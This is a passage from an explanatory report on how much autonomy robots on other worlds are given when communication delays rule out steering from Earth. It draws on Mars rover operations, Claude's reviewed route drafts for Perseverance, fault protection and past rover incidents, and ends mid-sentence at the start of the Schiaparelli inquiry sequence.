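# Governing Autonomous Robots on Other Worlds When Earth Cannot Intervene in Time

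## Why can no one on Earth steer a robot on Mars as it moves?

Space agencies have put robots on the Moon, Mars, asteroids and Saturn's moon Titan. NASA, the US space agency, operates two rovers on Mars, Curiosity and Perseverance. These robots make some decisions on their own because people on Earth are too far away to guide each movement. Governing them means deciding in advance how much a robot may do without approval, and who is accountable if that goes wrong. Both decisions depend on how quickly people on Earth can learn what a robot is doing and get instructions back to it.

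### Light time

A radio signal travels at the speed of light, 299,792 km a second, and no engineering will make it faster. The time a signal needs to travel between Earth and the robot, called the one-way light time, is the distance divided by that speed. Masood, Gupta and Vasisht (2026), in *Bandwidth, Latency, and 400 Million Kilometers*, put Mars between 55 and 400 million km from Earth, depending on where the two planets are in their orbits. The one-way light time therefore ranges from 183 to 1,334 seconds, or roughly 3 to 22 minutes.

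| Destination | Distance from Earth | One-way light time | There and back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | about 384,000 km | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| Mars, nearest | 55 million km | 3 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Asteroid Bennu, October 2020 | about 330 million km | 18 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Mars, farthest | 400 million km | 22 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Jupiter's moons | 590–970 million km | 33–54 minutes | 66–108 minutes |
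| Titan | 1.2–1.66 billion km | 67–92 minutes | 2.2–3.1 hours |

Near-Earth asteroids have no typical distance from Earth. Some pass closer than the Moon and later move to the far side of the Sun, so the table gives Bennu's distance in the month when NASA's OSIRIS-REx spacecraft collected a sample from it.

### The other waits

For a Mars rover, waiting for a turn to communicate by radio usually causes more of the delay than the signal's travel time does.

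Mars rotates once in about 24 hours and 40 minutes, a period that mission teams call a sol, so a rover has Earth above its horizon for only about half of each sol. Because Earth rotates too, NASA's Deep Space Network, the set of large antennas used to communicate with distant spacecraft, has sites in California, Spain and Australia so that at least one faces any given planet. But every interplanetary mission shares those antennas, so each gets scheduled time instead of a continuous connection. The network also has little spare capacity when a large antenna fails. It has only three 70-metre dishes, and in September 2025 the one in California turned too far, damaged its own cables and pipes, and went out of service.

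A rover can also send only a limited amount of data in the time it has to transmit. Perseverance can transmit straight to Earth, but only at hundreds of bits a second, as Masood and colleagues report. At 500 bits a second, a one-megabyte photograph would take about four and a half hours. So the rovers send most of their data to a relay orbiter, a spacecraft circling Mars that passes messages on to Earth. Perseverance can send data to one at up to 2 million bits a second, so the same photograph can reach the orbiter in as little as four seconds.

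A rover can relay data through an orbiter only when the orbiter is overhead. A low orbiter covers a small patch of ground and moves quickly across it. Masood and colleagues modelled a satellite 400 km up and found that it would pass over a given rover 2.8 times a sol, for about 26 minutes of contact in total. In practice, rovers get roughly a dozen relay contacts a week, or one every 14 hours on average. The orbiter stores the data until its scheduled time with an antenna on Earth. The link to Earth is also limited. The sharpest camera on NASA's Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter can collect 28 gigabits in six seconds, but the orbiter takes more than an hour to send that much to Earth at its best rate. People on Earth therefore have to judge a situation on Mars from the part of the data they chose to bring back.

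About every 26 months, at solar conjunction, the Sun lies close to the line between Earth and Mars and disrupts radio contact for up to two weeks. NASA withholds commands during that period because a spacecraft might receive a partial or distorted command and do something nobody intended, according to *NASA won't give up hope on silent MAVEN Mars probe* (2026). The most recent blackout ended on 16 January 2026.

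### A thinning relay fleet

Four orbiters now relay messages between Earth and robots on Mars: NASA's Mars Odyssey and Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter, and the European Space Agency's Mars Express and Trace Gas Orbiter. All four are primarily science missions.

Until December 2025 there was a fifth relay orbiter, NASA's MAVEN. On 6 December it passed behind Mars working normally, but the Deep Space Network heard no signal when it came out. NASA declared the mission over on 3 June 2026. Kuthunur (2026) reported in *'Best. Mars. Mission. Ever.' Scientists hail MAVEN's legacy* that MAVEN had handled just over 8% of relay sessions during its lifetime but nearly 18% of the science data sent up from the surface. NASA scheduled extra passes with the other orbiters and changed the rovers' daily plans. Tiffany Morgan, who directs NASA's Mars programme, described the effect as "a slight delay on occasion".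 That seems a fair description of losing one relay out of five, though it would fit the loss of two less well.

The Mars orbiter Odyssey may soon run out of fuel. In early November 2026, one of the wheels it spins to turn itself stopped moving. Another had failed more than a decade earlier, so Odyssey now has only two of the three it needs and must fire thrusters to hold its position. Before this fault, it had enough fuel to last at least until the end of 2028. NASA now estimates that the fuel will last one to two months, according to UA.News' *NASA suspends two Mars missions’ science operations*, which relays reporting by Ars Technica. Engineers got the stalled wheel to move in a test but don't yet know whether it will keep working.

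Perseverance has a separate problem that more orbiters would not solve. On 30 October its main relay radio went silent, and the backup turned out to transmit at about half its expected power. The team stopped using both radios while it investigated, leaving the rover only its slow direct link to Earth. NASA (2026) announced on 19 November that teams were investigating the faults on both spacecraft. By 30 November the agency had not confirmed that either spacecraft was back to normal, according to Techno-Science's *Series of failures on Mars*.

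Communications orbiters at Mars are slow to replace because launch opportunities come about 26 months apart. In September 2026, NASA awarded Blue Origin a contract worth up to about $700 million for a dedicated communications orbiter, to be delivered by the end of 2028 and operating at Mars by 2030. UA.News reports that the project is on hold because a competitor, Rocket Lab, has protested the award.

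### The decision loop

These waits add up to the decision loop, the total time between an event at the robot and the arrival of a human response.

**Decision loop = wait for downlink + light time + analysis on Earth + wait for uplink + light time**

(Downlink is the robot's message to Earth, and uplink is the reply. The time needed to transmit the data counts as part of each wait.)

A simple rule follows. People on Earth can prevent a harm only if it takes longer to develop than the decision loop.

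Perseverance has a top speed of about 4 cm a second. Even if a relay were always overhead and someone on Earth reacted instantly, a signal would need a little over 44 minutes to travel to Earth and back with Mars at its farthest. A rover moving at that speed would cover about 107 m in that time. With Mars at its nearest, it would still cover about 15 m during the round trip. By the time a driver on Earth sees a rock just ahead of the wheels, the rover has already hit or passed it.

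Waiting for relay passes and preparing commands add to the signal's travel time. If the rover meets trouble in mid-afternoon, the next usable relay pass might come two hours later. The team then spends eight hours studying the data and preparing commands, and the next chance to send them comes seven hours after that, on the following Martian morning. These three figures are illustrative, but they fit the usual schedule of one new plan per sol. With 22 minutes of light time each way, the full loop takes 17 hours and 44 minutes. The rover could drive two and a half kilometres in that time if it didn't park for the night.

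Light time makes up only about 4% of that total. If Mars were at its closest point to Earth, the delay would be 38 minutes shorter, out of nearly 18 hours. Extra relay passes or quicker work on Earth could therefore speed up human control much more than a closer Mars would. But these changes can't reduce the delay below the light time, which is already too long for anyone on Earth to steer a robot as it moves.

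When Earth cannot respond in time, a rover needs onboard autonomy, the ability to choose and carry out actions without a new command from Earth. Perseverance used a modest form of it during its radio fault. The radio normally sends the rover's main computer a regular pulse. When 25 pulses in a row failed to arrive, which took about 100 seconds, the computer switched to the backup radio and put the rover into safe mode, a protective state in which a spacecraft stops its normal work, keeps itself powered and waits for instructions (Discover Magazine, *Science on Mars Paused as NASA Investigates Mysterious Issue With the Perseverance*). Even when Mars is nearest to Earth, a radio signal takes longer than 100 seconds to travel between them, so the rover had done what it could about the fault before anyone on Earth could have known of it.

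MAVEN is a more awkward case because signal delay doesn't seem to have been the problem. According to CBS News' *NASA declares end of mission for long-lasting Mars orbiter*, the failure happened during a 20-to-30-minute pass behind Mars, and MAVEN came out in safe mode, spinning 2.7 times a minute. The spin then drained its batteries over several hours. Mars was close to its farthest from Earth that month, but a signal could still make the round trip in about 40 minutes, so the delay alone would have left time to respond. But the normal signal never arrived, and engineers learned about the spin only later, from fragments in recorded radio data. They sent commands to restart the computer without hearing anything back. The root cause is still unknown, so it is hard to say whether a prompt command would have saved the spacecraft. Either way, engineers didn't learn about the spin in time to respond,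 so a shorter signal delay would not have helped.

A team can avoid some of these risks by having the robot stop and wait for approval before each step, known as ground-in-the-loop control, but the robot then covers less ground. Perseverance took more than five years to drive its first 26.2 miles (42 km), an average of about 23 m a day, or under ten minutes of driving at full speed. Masood and colleagues link such figures to the slow control loop, but note that difficult terrain and careful science also contribute. Stopping also doesn't protect a robot from dangers other than its own next move, such as a failing battery.

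### Why the Moon is different

People have driven rovers on the Moon from Earth. The Soviet Union landed Lunokhod 1 in 1970 and Lunokhod 2 in 1973, and crews of five at a station in Crimea steered them using television images. The first covered about 10 km and the second about 39 km.

At its slower speed of 0.8 km an hour, Lunokhod 1 moved about 60 cm during the 2.6 seconds a signal takes to travel to the Moon and back. The television system was a bigger problem, because it sent still frames as much as 20 seconds apart, and the rover could travel more than 4 m between them. The crews coped by driving slowly and stopping often, but they could still make mistakes. Lunokhod 2's mission ended after the rover ran into a crater wall and picked up dust that made it overheat.

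The same method would work on Mars, but too slowly for most purposes. If the driver let the rover move only half a metre between looks, it would cover about 8 m in twelve hours when Mars is farthest from Earth, even with an unbroken radio link. The Moon's far side never faces Earth, so a rover there has no direct line of sight and depends on a relay, as the Mars rovers do.

### Supervision, intervention and accountability

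"Human control" can mean supervision, which is checking what a robot does; intervention, which is being able to change or stop what it does; or accountability, which is having to answer for what it did. Delay affects some of these more than others.

The decision-loop rule limits intervention, but supervision can continue across a long delay, although the supervisor sees only past events, and only those covered by the data sent back. Lopez-Francos, Shalal and Gallagher (2026), in *Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent Anomaly Triage*, propose a system for crewed spacecraft that separates intervention from supervision. Automatic protective steps that people approved beforehand run at once when delay would be unacceptable, and staff on Earth review the record and offer advice when contact allows. So far the researchers have shown a prototype running one scenario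 from start to finish, and they don't claim that it improves anyone's decisions.

A State or company can answer for a rover's conduct months later, provided that someone can establish what the rover did. The legal authority over the rover and the duty to answer for it are the same at 22 light-minutes as at one. *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy*, an essay in The Space Review on governing across long delays, argues that jurisdiction "begins to decay with distance" once replies arrive too late to matter, and this claim should be treated with caution. The essay is right that an order from Earth is of little use after the emergency has passed, but that is a loss of the ability to intervene rather than of jurisdiction.

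That duty comes mainly from the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. The treaty binds States, including for what their companies do in space. It applies to private operators through the States that must authorise and supervise their activities.

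## What do people decide, and what is left to the robot?

The treaty holds States responsible for what their robots do, but people choose only some of a robot's actions. People on Earth choose where the Perseverance rover should go and what it should study, and its software works out much of the rest. The rover's operators at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which Caltech manages for NASA, have published a good deal about how they divide the work between people and software.

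### One planning cycle

A typical cycle runs as follows.

1. Images and readings arrive from Mars. Engineers check the rover's condition and work out how much of the previous plan it completed. If something looks wrong, they can hold back the next drive or arm movement.
2. Scientists choose goals, such as a rock to study or a ridge to reach. Engineers can object to a goal that looks too risky, and the two groups often have to bargain.
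3. Engineers called rover planners draw the route. They set waypoints, fixed locations where the rover takes up a new set of instructions, usually no more than 100 m apart. They also mark keep-out zones that the rover must not enter, and decide how much freedom its driving software will have.
4. The team runs the commands through a simulation of the rover and changes whatever looks unsafe.
5. The team approves the plan and sends it through the Deep Space Network. Until then, people can still change any part of it or cancel it.
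6. The rover carries out the plan. Its software can stop a drive if, for example, the wheels slip too much.
7. The rover reports back, and the team starts again. Rover planners can replay a drive in a visualisation tool called Caspian, which displays the paths the software considered and helps them understand why it chose one of them, according to JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars*.

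One plan often covers more than one sol. If contact allows, the team can replace the later part while the rover is still working through the plan. But step 5 is the last chance to refuse anything the rover will do before the next contact.

All this checking requires staff. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 25 members of the robotic operations team left between September 2024 and December 2025, which cut its size by 53%. Because of budget cuts, JPL replaced only 40% of them. The paper still describes the period as very productive, but a smaller team has an obvious reason to hand more work to software.

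### Driving between waypoints

The rover's driving software, AutoNav, finds a path between waypoints. Paired cameras photograph the ground ahead from slightly different positions, and the software uses the differences between the images to build a height map. It compares possible paths across the map and rejects those that would tilt the rover too far, run into a rock or cross a keep-out zone. The rover starts along the best remaining path, and the software repeats the comparison as new images come in.

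The rover also tracks features from one image to the next to measure how far it has moved, a technique called visual odometry. On loose sand, this distance can be much shorter than expected from the turning of the wheels.

Rover planners decide how far to rely on AutoNav. In the standard mode, the rover steers around obstacles on its own. In guarded mode, it checks the ground in the same way but stops when it finds an obstacle in its path. In unguarded mode, it follows the path sent from Earth and ignores any hazard map it has made. Maimone and colleagues calculate that by 11 December 2025 Perseverance had driven 31.9 km (75% of its total) in the standard mode and 9.9 km (23%) unguarded. They write that over 90% of all driving was autonomous, which seems inconsistent with their own breakdown. The 75% figure is the better guide to how often the rover could choose its own way around obstacles.

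That is still a large change from earlier rovers. According to Volpe, in *MER Surface Navigation*, Spirit and Opportunity, which landed in 2004, used autonomous driving technologies for roughly 30% of their distance in the first 18 months. That figure seems to include drives where the rover only measured its own slip. Perseverance doesn't seem to lose time by choosing its own path. It averaged 93 m an hour in the standard mode and 82 m an hour unguarded, though planners may save unguarded driving for difficult ground. On its longest day, 19 June 2025, it covered 411.7 m, all but about 9 m of that in the standard mode. Dangelantonio (2026), in *JPL's Perseverance Mars rover breaks off-world distance record*, reported in October that Perseverance had driven farther than any other vehicle on another planet.

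People set the limits within which AutoNav works, and they sometimes set them badly. At landing, the software was limited to slopes of 16 degrees or less, a figure based on how a test rover had performed on pure sand. The limit caused little trouble for three years. Then, between 20 March and 24 May 2024, the ground was so steep or rocky that AutoNav was no use, and planners had to direct every drive. Engineers simulated many drives to find which limits they could safely relax, and the rover began using the revised software in August 2025. JPL kept some of the new features switched off because it had removed motors from its test rover on Earth and could not finish the tests in time.

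People can also loosen a safety rule for a single drive. In late 2024, Perseverance crossed ground so featureless that visual odometry kept failing, which cut short two drives. For the next drive, on 3 December, planners switched off the rule that stops the rover after such failures and instead required one successful measurement every 20 m. They chose that distance because the rover is designed to be able to free itself even after turning its wheels for 20 m without moving forward. The ground was firm, and after 26 m the rover reached terrain with enough detail for the measurements to work again.

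### The routes that Claude drafted

Perseverance drove 210 m on 8 December 2025 and 246 m on 10 December, both times along routes that an AI model on Earth had drafted. The model was Claude, a general-purpose model from the company Anthropic that can interpret images as well as text. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) calls these the first drives on another world planned by artificial intelligence.

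JPL engineers gave Claude information from years of driving the rover. Claude used images from the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter and terrain slope data to identify boulder fields, sand ripples and other hazards. It joined ten-metre segments into a route, criticised and revised its own draft, and wrote the commands in the programming language that rover planners use. The engineers reviewed and edited the draft, and tested the commands in the usual simulation, which checked more than 500,000 variables. On Mars, the rover's own software drove. The second drive lasted two and a half hours and averaged about 98 m an hour, close to the rover's usual pace with AutoNav.

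JPL and Anthropic describe the human role in planning the drive differently. JPL says the AI created a route "without the input of human route planners", using the same images and data that those planners rely on. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* says that JPL's engineers made minor changes, and that Claude had not seen the rover's ground-level images. Those images showed sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor more clearly, and the drivers adjusted the route there. JPL's phrase may refer only to the first draft, in which case the two accounts agree on the order of events but still differ on which images Claude had.

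Anthropic, which sells the model, also reports that the engineers estimate this method will cut route-planning time in half. Two drives are too few to test that estimate, and the time saved would depend on how carefully people kept checking the drafts.

In step 3, Claude did a job that people normally do, and people could still change or reject the route before sending it to the rover. None of this gave the rover any new freedom on Mars.

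### Finding its own position

Visual odometry estimates a rover's position by adding up its movements, so small errors build up over a long drive. These errors affect safety as well as science. Keep-out zones are marked on a map, so a rover with a wrong position estimate can enter a hazard while its software places it outside the zone.

Mars Global Localization lets the rover correct its estimate of its position without waiting for people. The team first sends up a map made from orbital images. After a drive, the rover photographs its surroundings, converts the images into an overhead view and searches for the matching place on the map. If it finds a reliable match, it updates its position estimate and the uncertainty of that estimate.

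Maimone and colleagues describe the first full run, on 2 February 2026. The rover had finished a 159 m autonomous drive in a region for which it had a map with 50 cm pixels. It took five pairs of images and tried three times to find a match. The first attempt failed because of a memory error, but the next two gave identical answers, so the rover accepted the result. A second run, on 16 February, needed only two attempts.

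The rover repeats the calculation because the hardware can make errors. The program runs on a commercial processor that Perseverance originally carried to communicate with the Ingenuity helicopter. The processor is more than 20 times as fast as the rover's main computers, but its memory has no protection against radiation, and engineers have found at least 46 bits that can't reliably hold their value. They wrote software to avoid the faulty areas of memory, and the rover accepts a position only if two runs agree to within about 10 cm.

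The team hopes this will allow drives of a kilometre or more in a single plan. People would still choose the map and the destination, but the rover would travel much farther between checks from Earth.

### Choosing rocks

After a long drive, the rover is somewhere that nobody has examined at ground level. A program called AEGIS (Autonomous Exploration for Gathering Increased Science) lets the rover immediately choose a rock to target with its laser instrument, which needs precise aim. Without AEGIS, the rover would have to wait for scientists to see the new images, or fire at a spot chosen without them.

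AEGIS searches an image for closed outlines likely to be rocks. It measures properties such as size, shape and brightness, discards targets the instrument can't safely reach, and ranks the rest by how well they match a description scientists supplied in advance. The rover then aims the laser at the highest-ranked target and records the light from the vaporised rock, which reveals its composition. Curiosity has used AEGIS routinely since 2016, and Perseverance has it too. Raymond Francis and colleagues reported in 2017 that AEGIS picked the kind of material scientists wanted more than 93% of the time on Curiosity, compared with about 24% expected without it.

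*Adaptive sampling with PIXL on the Mars Perseverance rover* (2024) traces how this kind of delegation grew. Spirit and Opportunity searched their own images for dust devils, and Opportunity later looked for rocks worth photographing again during long drives. That rock detection led to Curiosity's targeting software. Perseverance extends the idea to PIXL, an X-ray instrument at the end of its arm that scans a rock point by point. PIXL analyses its readings as it scans and can spend longer on points with a composition that scientists asked for. People still choose the rock and approve the arm's placement.

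A bad choice by AEGIS or PIXL usually wastes a little time and energy on an uninteresting measurement, so there is little reason to make the rover wait for approval.

### Rearranging the day

Until October 2023, people set the time of each task on Perseverance in advance. They couldn't know exactly how long a drive would last or how cold a motor would be, so they made cautious guesses and added a margin (Parjan and Gaines, 2024, *In OBP We Trust*). If a task finished early, the rover often sat idle until the next one. That wasted energy, because Perseverance uses more power when awake than it generates.

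Since 5 October 2023, software called the Onboard Planner has scheduled the rover's tasks on Mars. The team sends a list of tasks with conditions, such as how long each may take, how much energy it needs and what has to happen first. The planner takes the tasks one at a time and finds a time for each that meets its conditions. It also decides when the rover sleeps, wakes and warms its equipment, but it can't add new observations.

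Reich and Chien (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner*, list the events that make it rebuild the schedule:

- a new plan begins
- the rover wakes up
- a task fails, or finishes well before or after its expected time
- a timer runs out, roughly every hour while the rover is awake

Between rebuilds, a simpler process checks once a second whether it can start the next task early or needs to delay it.

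Heating is an example of where the savings come from. A motor has to be warm before it moves, so a plan with fixed times has to leave enough heating time for a cold day. The planner uses the actual temperature, so it can start the heater later on a warmer day. It can also start the task early if the motor is ready and the team has allowed it.

The planner also has limited computing power. A modern phone has about 50 times as much as the planner's processor, which also runs software that keeps the rover safe. Its designers therefore kept the planner simple. Once it has scheduled a task, it doesn't move that task to make room for another, so it can miss a better schedule. This simplicity means that it normally finishes in under 30 seconds, and it allowed engineers to prove that the planner always finishes.

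Chien (2025) reported in *Trusted AI on Mars* that by 25 September 2025 the planner had run 384 plans over 656 sols and rebuilt its schedule 10,688 times, or about 28 times for every plan that people sent. In a later talk with the same title, Chien (2026) put the totals at more than 400 plans and 700 sols by December 2025. JPL has gone back to fixed times for solar conjunction, but never because of a fault in the planner.

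Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reported on 28 October that a paper had put the gain in the rover's science productivity at more than 10%. That seems plausible given an earlier figure from the planner's own team. People can mark some tasks as optional, so that they run only if there is energy and time to spare. In what Chien calls an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, 96% of those tasks succeeded, and they added about 7.7% to the rover's direct activities. He sees more value in the rover ending a sol with more energy left, because it can then skip a sol of recharging and finish multi-sol sequences of work sooner. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) also reports that idle time has fallen significantly.

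With the planner, people approve a set of conditions that many timetables could satisfy, rather than the single timetable they used to approve, and they don't know which timetable the rover will follow. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (2020) describes tools meant to reduce that uncertainty. Software on Earth uses the same core scheduling method as the rover, so the team can predict how the planner may behave and see which conditions to alter. Reich and Chien explain that engineers can later rerun the rover's scheduling code from the conditions it recorded and reconstruct each step. This matters for accountability because the rover can't send home a full record of every schedule it considered.

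Those predictions can't cover everything. A cold motor or a task that ends ten minutes late can change what follows, so there are far too many possible schedules to test them all. JPL instead tested individual functions, such as heating and waking, and ran plans it adapted from about 500 sols of real operations. Before the switch, it ran three short trials on Mars in 2023 and trained more than 150 staff. Development had begun in 2016.

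### Why people still direct the arm

People on Earth still make most of the decisions about arm work and sampling. Waiting for them delays the work but seldom loses the target, since a rock will still be there the next day. A mistake can do more harm than a delay, because sampling uses up tubes that nobody can replace. In spring 2025, with eight sample tubes left, scientists asked engineers for a way to empty a tube in case the rover found a better rock later. The method works only if the team has left the tube unsealed.

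The work can also require great precision. In February 2025, scientists wanted to use SHERLOC, a spectrometer on the arm, to examine the powder around a fresh drill hole. The powder formed a steep cone around the hole, which was 27 mm wide. SHERLOC could no longer focus itself, so the arm had to hold it within half a millimetre of the right distance.

Engineers leveled the powder by pressing it with the flat plate of a contact sensor on the rover's arm. They waited for new photographs and chose the target from those, which cut the sideways uncertainty from 27.8 mm to 5.4 mm. The rover measured the final distance itself, just before it placed the instrument. The job took six days from drilling to measurement. A preset rule probably couldn't have covered this, since nobody had designed the sensor to level powder.

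Some choices involve disagreement about how much risk to accept. In March 2025 the team wanted to grind a patch on a rock called Great Mountain. Operators noted that its surface was more uneven than their guidelines allowed, but scientists were very interested in it, so the team went ahead. The drill's stabilisers slipped, and the attempt failed. In July the scientists pushed for a rather small rock, Drakes Point. Engineers debated whether drilling it could damage the rover and concluded that at worst it would interrupt the work. The rock moved and the software stopped the arm, but the drill had already gone deep enough to expose a useful patch. Maimone and colleagues say that recovering from a slip often takes one or more sols, so the team has to decide whether a rock is worth the time.

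The arm does have some autonomy, because it stops by itself when forces exceed limits that people set.

### Robots that divide work among themselves

CADRE (Cooperative Autonomous Distributed Robotic Exploration) is a JPL project to send three small rovers to the Moon. Operators will give the group a goal, such as mapping an area, without commanding each rover separately. The rovers are designed to choose a leader, which assigns the work. Each then finds its own path and shares its findings by radio. They will also have to coordinate when they shut down to cool, which they need to do regularly to avoid overheating during the lunar day.

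The Moon is close enough for people to intervene within seconds when the radio link is open, so distance alone doesn't require this design. The project tests teamwork that would be more useful farther away. Rabideau, Dhamani and colleagues (2025) call it a technology demonstration in *Planning, scheduling, and execution on the Moon*. Several people who worked on Perseverance's planner are involved in the project.

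In February 2025, Reich and Chien listed CADRE as due to fly that year. Intuitive Machines, which is providing the lander, later planned the flight for the second half of 2026. Until the rovers are working on the Moon, the evidence that they can divide tasks among themselves comes from tests on Earth.

CADRE's decisions are also harder to review afterwards. If one rover drives into trouble, the cause might be its own path, the leader's assignment or bad data from another rover, so investigators would need records of all three.

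### General-purpose models on board

The December drives are good evidence that a general-purpose model can draft a usable route with engineers checking it, but weak evidence for putting such a model on a rover. In the same announcement, Matt Wallace, who manages JPL's Exploration Systems Office, spoke of intelligent systems in rovers, helicopters and drones as something to imagine.

Computing power is one obstacle. The commercial processor that handles localization has 2 GB of memory, some of it faulty. A fairly small language model, with 7 billion parameters compressed to 4 bits each, would need 3.5 GB just to store them. A future rover could carry better hardware, but that hardware would have to survive radiation and run on very little power.

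Testing may take longer to solve. Engineers could prove that the Onboard Planner always finishes, and they can rerun its code to see why it made a choice. They have no comparable proof that a large language model will always produce a safe route, so in December they checked the model's output with a simulation and human review, both on Earth. A rover that used a model to plan its next drive without waiting for Earth would lose the human review and would need some version of the simulation on board.

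A more cautious design would let a model on the rover suggest waypoints, while AutoNav and the existing limits could still stop the drive. Even this looks years from routine use, since the much simpler planner took seven years to reach it.

The table sets out where the last human veto now falls for each function, with CADRE's entry describing its design.

| Function | Who sets the goal | Who picks the action | Last moment for a human veto |
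|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoints | Scientists and rover planners | Rover planners (Claude drafted two routes in December 2025) | Before uplink |
| Path between waypoints | Rover planners | AutoNav | Before uplink |
| Rock for the laser | Scientists, who describe the kind they want | AEGIS | Before uplink, without having seen the rock |
| Timing of tasks | Scientists and engineers | Onboard Planner | Before uplink, or at a later contact for tasks not yet started |
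| Position on the map | Engineers, who supply the map | Mars Global Localization | Before uplink; people can correct the position later |
| Arm work and sampling | Scientists | Engineers, with force limits that stop the arm | Before uplink of each stage |
| CADRE's shared tasks | Operators on Earth | The lead rover assigns work; each rover picks its path | During the task, if the radio link is open |

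## What happens when a robot fails and help cannot arrive in time?

After the last chance for a human veto, a robot in trouble can use only the responses people gave it beforehand. A rover usually stops. Curiosity did not complete 116 of the 738 drives it attempted in its first seven years on Mars, but it is still working. A parked rover is normally no worse off an hour later, so people can take their time. A lander under its parachute or a helicopter in the air cannot stop and wait. A probe approaching an asteroid can't wait on the surface either, but it can back away because the asteroid's gravity is so weak.

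### How a spacecraft protects itself

Designs differ, but the protection usually works in this order.

1. The computer compares sensor readings with limits that engineers have set. The rovers Spirit and Opportunity checked their tilt, suspension angles and motor currents up to eight times a second, according to Biesiadecki, Leger and Maimone (2007), in *Tradeoffs Between Directed and Autonomous Driving on the Mars Exploration Rovers*.
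2. The computer may wait to see whether the reading persists, since a single bad value could be noise.
3. It tries a narrow response, such as stopping a motor or switching to a spare part.
4. If that isn't enough, the spacecraft enters safe mode. It turns off instruments and other equipment it can do without, secures its power and temperature, and sets up a slow but dependable radio link.
5. People on Earth study the data, look for the cause and restore normal work in stages.

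Step 5 depends on a working radio. If the receiver has failed, the spacecraft can't receive a command to fix the problem. Many spacecraft therefore have a command-loss timer, a countdown that restarts whenever a valid command arrives. If the countdown reaches zero, the computer treats the silence as a fault in its own equipment and tries other receivers, antennas and radio settings. Engineers have to make the countdown longer than any planned silence, such as during solar conjunction, or the spacecraft will begin a recovery it doesn't need.

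People can also set off the timer by mistake. In April 1978, Voyager 2, NASA's probe to the outer planets, switched to its backup receiver because controllers had sent it no command for a week. The backup was faulty, and after the spacecraft switched back, the main receiver failed for good. Voyager 2 has depended on the faulty backup ever since. It can still receive commands because engineers calculate the narrow band of frequencies the backup can pick up and transmit within it.

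A timer cannot help a spacecraft that has no power. The Mars rover Opportunity stopped communicating on 10 June 2018, when a dust storm blocked the sunlight it ran on. NASA sent more than a thousand commands over the next eight months, received no reply, and ended the mission in February 2019.

### Opportunity in the sand

Fault detection also works only for faults that someone thought to look for. On 26 April 2005, Opportunity set out on a 90 m drive across a Martian plain. After nearly 40 m, its wheels began slipping in a ripple of sand about a third of a metre high, according to *Opportunity Begins Careful Rollout* (2005). The team named the place Purgatory. *Two Years of Visual Odometry on the Mars Exploration Rovers*, by Maimone, Cheng and Matthies, reports that the wheels turned far enough for another 50 m of travel while the rover advanced only 2 m.

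None of the routine checks stopped the drive, presumably because the rover was fairly level and its motors were running normally. In this driving mode it measured distance by counting wheel turns, so its position estimate showed steady progress.

Opportunity's top speed in that mode was 124 m an hour, so its wheels must have been digging for at least 24 minutes. Mars was about 210 million km away that day, so a signal took nearly 12 minutes to travel each way. Even with an unbroken link and an instant reaction, an order to stop would have reached the rover at about the time the drive ended. In practice, the team sent commands at most once a sol.

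Planners had chosen this "blind" mode because it was fast. Measuring its real movement throughout would have limited the rover to 10 m an hour. The 90 m drive would then have taken nine hours, and the solar panels provided enough energy for at most four hours. Biesiadecki and colleagues add that none of the many ripples on the plain had threatened the rover before.

But the team already had a less demanding check. After a potato-sized rock jammed one of Spirit's wheels, its drivers began using visual odometry at intervals to see how badly the wheels were slipping. About two weeks before Opportunity got stuck, Spirit stopped itself at 90% slip, with rocks about to fall into a wheel. It recovered in one day, according to NASA slides. This makes Opportunity's blind drive look more avoidable, although Spirit was climbing hills at the time and Opportunity was on flat ground that had caused no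 trouble.

The rescue was slow and relied on people. Engineers on Earth tested ways to free the rover for more than two weeks before the first attempt on 13 May. They then commanded about 2 m of wheel turns at a time. After each command, the rover compared images to see whether it had moved. It went on to the next command if it had barely moved, but stopped for people to check if it had moved noticeably or the software couldn't tell. The sand was often too smooth for the software to find features to follow, so it used the rover's own wheel tracks.

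Opportunity's wheels slipped by about 99% for three weeks. The rover came free on 4 June, after turning its wheels the equivalent of 192 m to move one metre, according to JPL's *NASA's Opportunity Rover Rolls Free on Mars*. Maimone and colleagues say the escape took 39 sols, while Bell, in *Purgatory Track (right)*, counts 38. The difference may come from counting Earth days instead of sols, since 38 sols last 39 Earth days.

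No software on the rover could have replaced this work. Opportunity could not recognise loose sand in advance, let alone build a copy of the ripple and experiment with it. The delay did little harm because the rover's situation wasn't getting worse.

From then on, the team limited blind driving on sand to short stretches, initially 5 m, each followed by a slip check. On sol 603, Opportunity stopped after the first 5 m of a planned 45 m drive because its wheels had slipped by 44.5%, above the human-set limit of 40% (*Opportunity Backs Out Of Potentially Sticky Situation* (2005)). Two sols later it drove back to firmer ground. A 40% limit would not have suited every place, because it had proved too sensitive in early tests on Spirit.

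### When stopping would lose the mission

Safe mode is suitable as an automatic response partly because people can undo it. Lopez-Francos and colleagues' design requires any pre-approved step that runs automatically when no crew is present to be reversible. Their main example comes from the International Space Station, where an alarm in January 2015 indicated an ammonia leak. Software stopped the ventilation, and the crew sheltered in the Russian segment until controllers traced the alarm to a faulty electronic unit. The precaution proved unnecessary, but it was easy to reverse.

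If a lander entered safe mode halfway through its descent, shutting down equipment and waiting for instructions, it would hit the ground before they arrived. Engineers therefore suppress safe mode during landings and other maneuvers that cannot be paused, or replace it with responses that keep the maneuver going. In July 2004, NASA's Cassini spacecraft had to fire its engine for 96 minutes to enter orbit around Saturn, when signals took 84 minutes each way. If it had stopped the engine and waited for instructions, it would have flown past the planet. Engineers had given it a spare engine and programmed it to continue the burn.

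Suppressing safe mode means deciding in advance which warnings the machine should override. The European Space Agency (ESA) lost its Schiaparelli lander on 19 October 2016 after one such override. ESA's *ExoMars 2016* (2017) is the published report of the inquiry. In it Toni Tolker-Nielsen (2017), the agency's Inspector General and chairman of the inquiry board, gives this sequence, in Universal Time:

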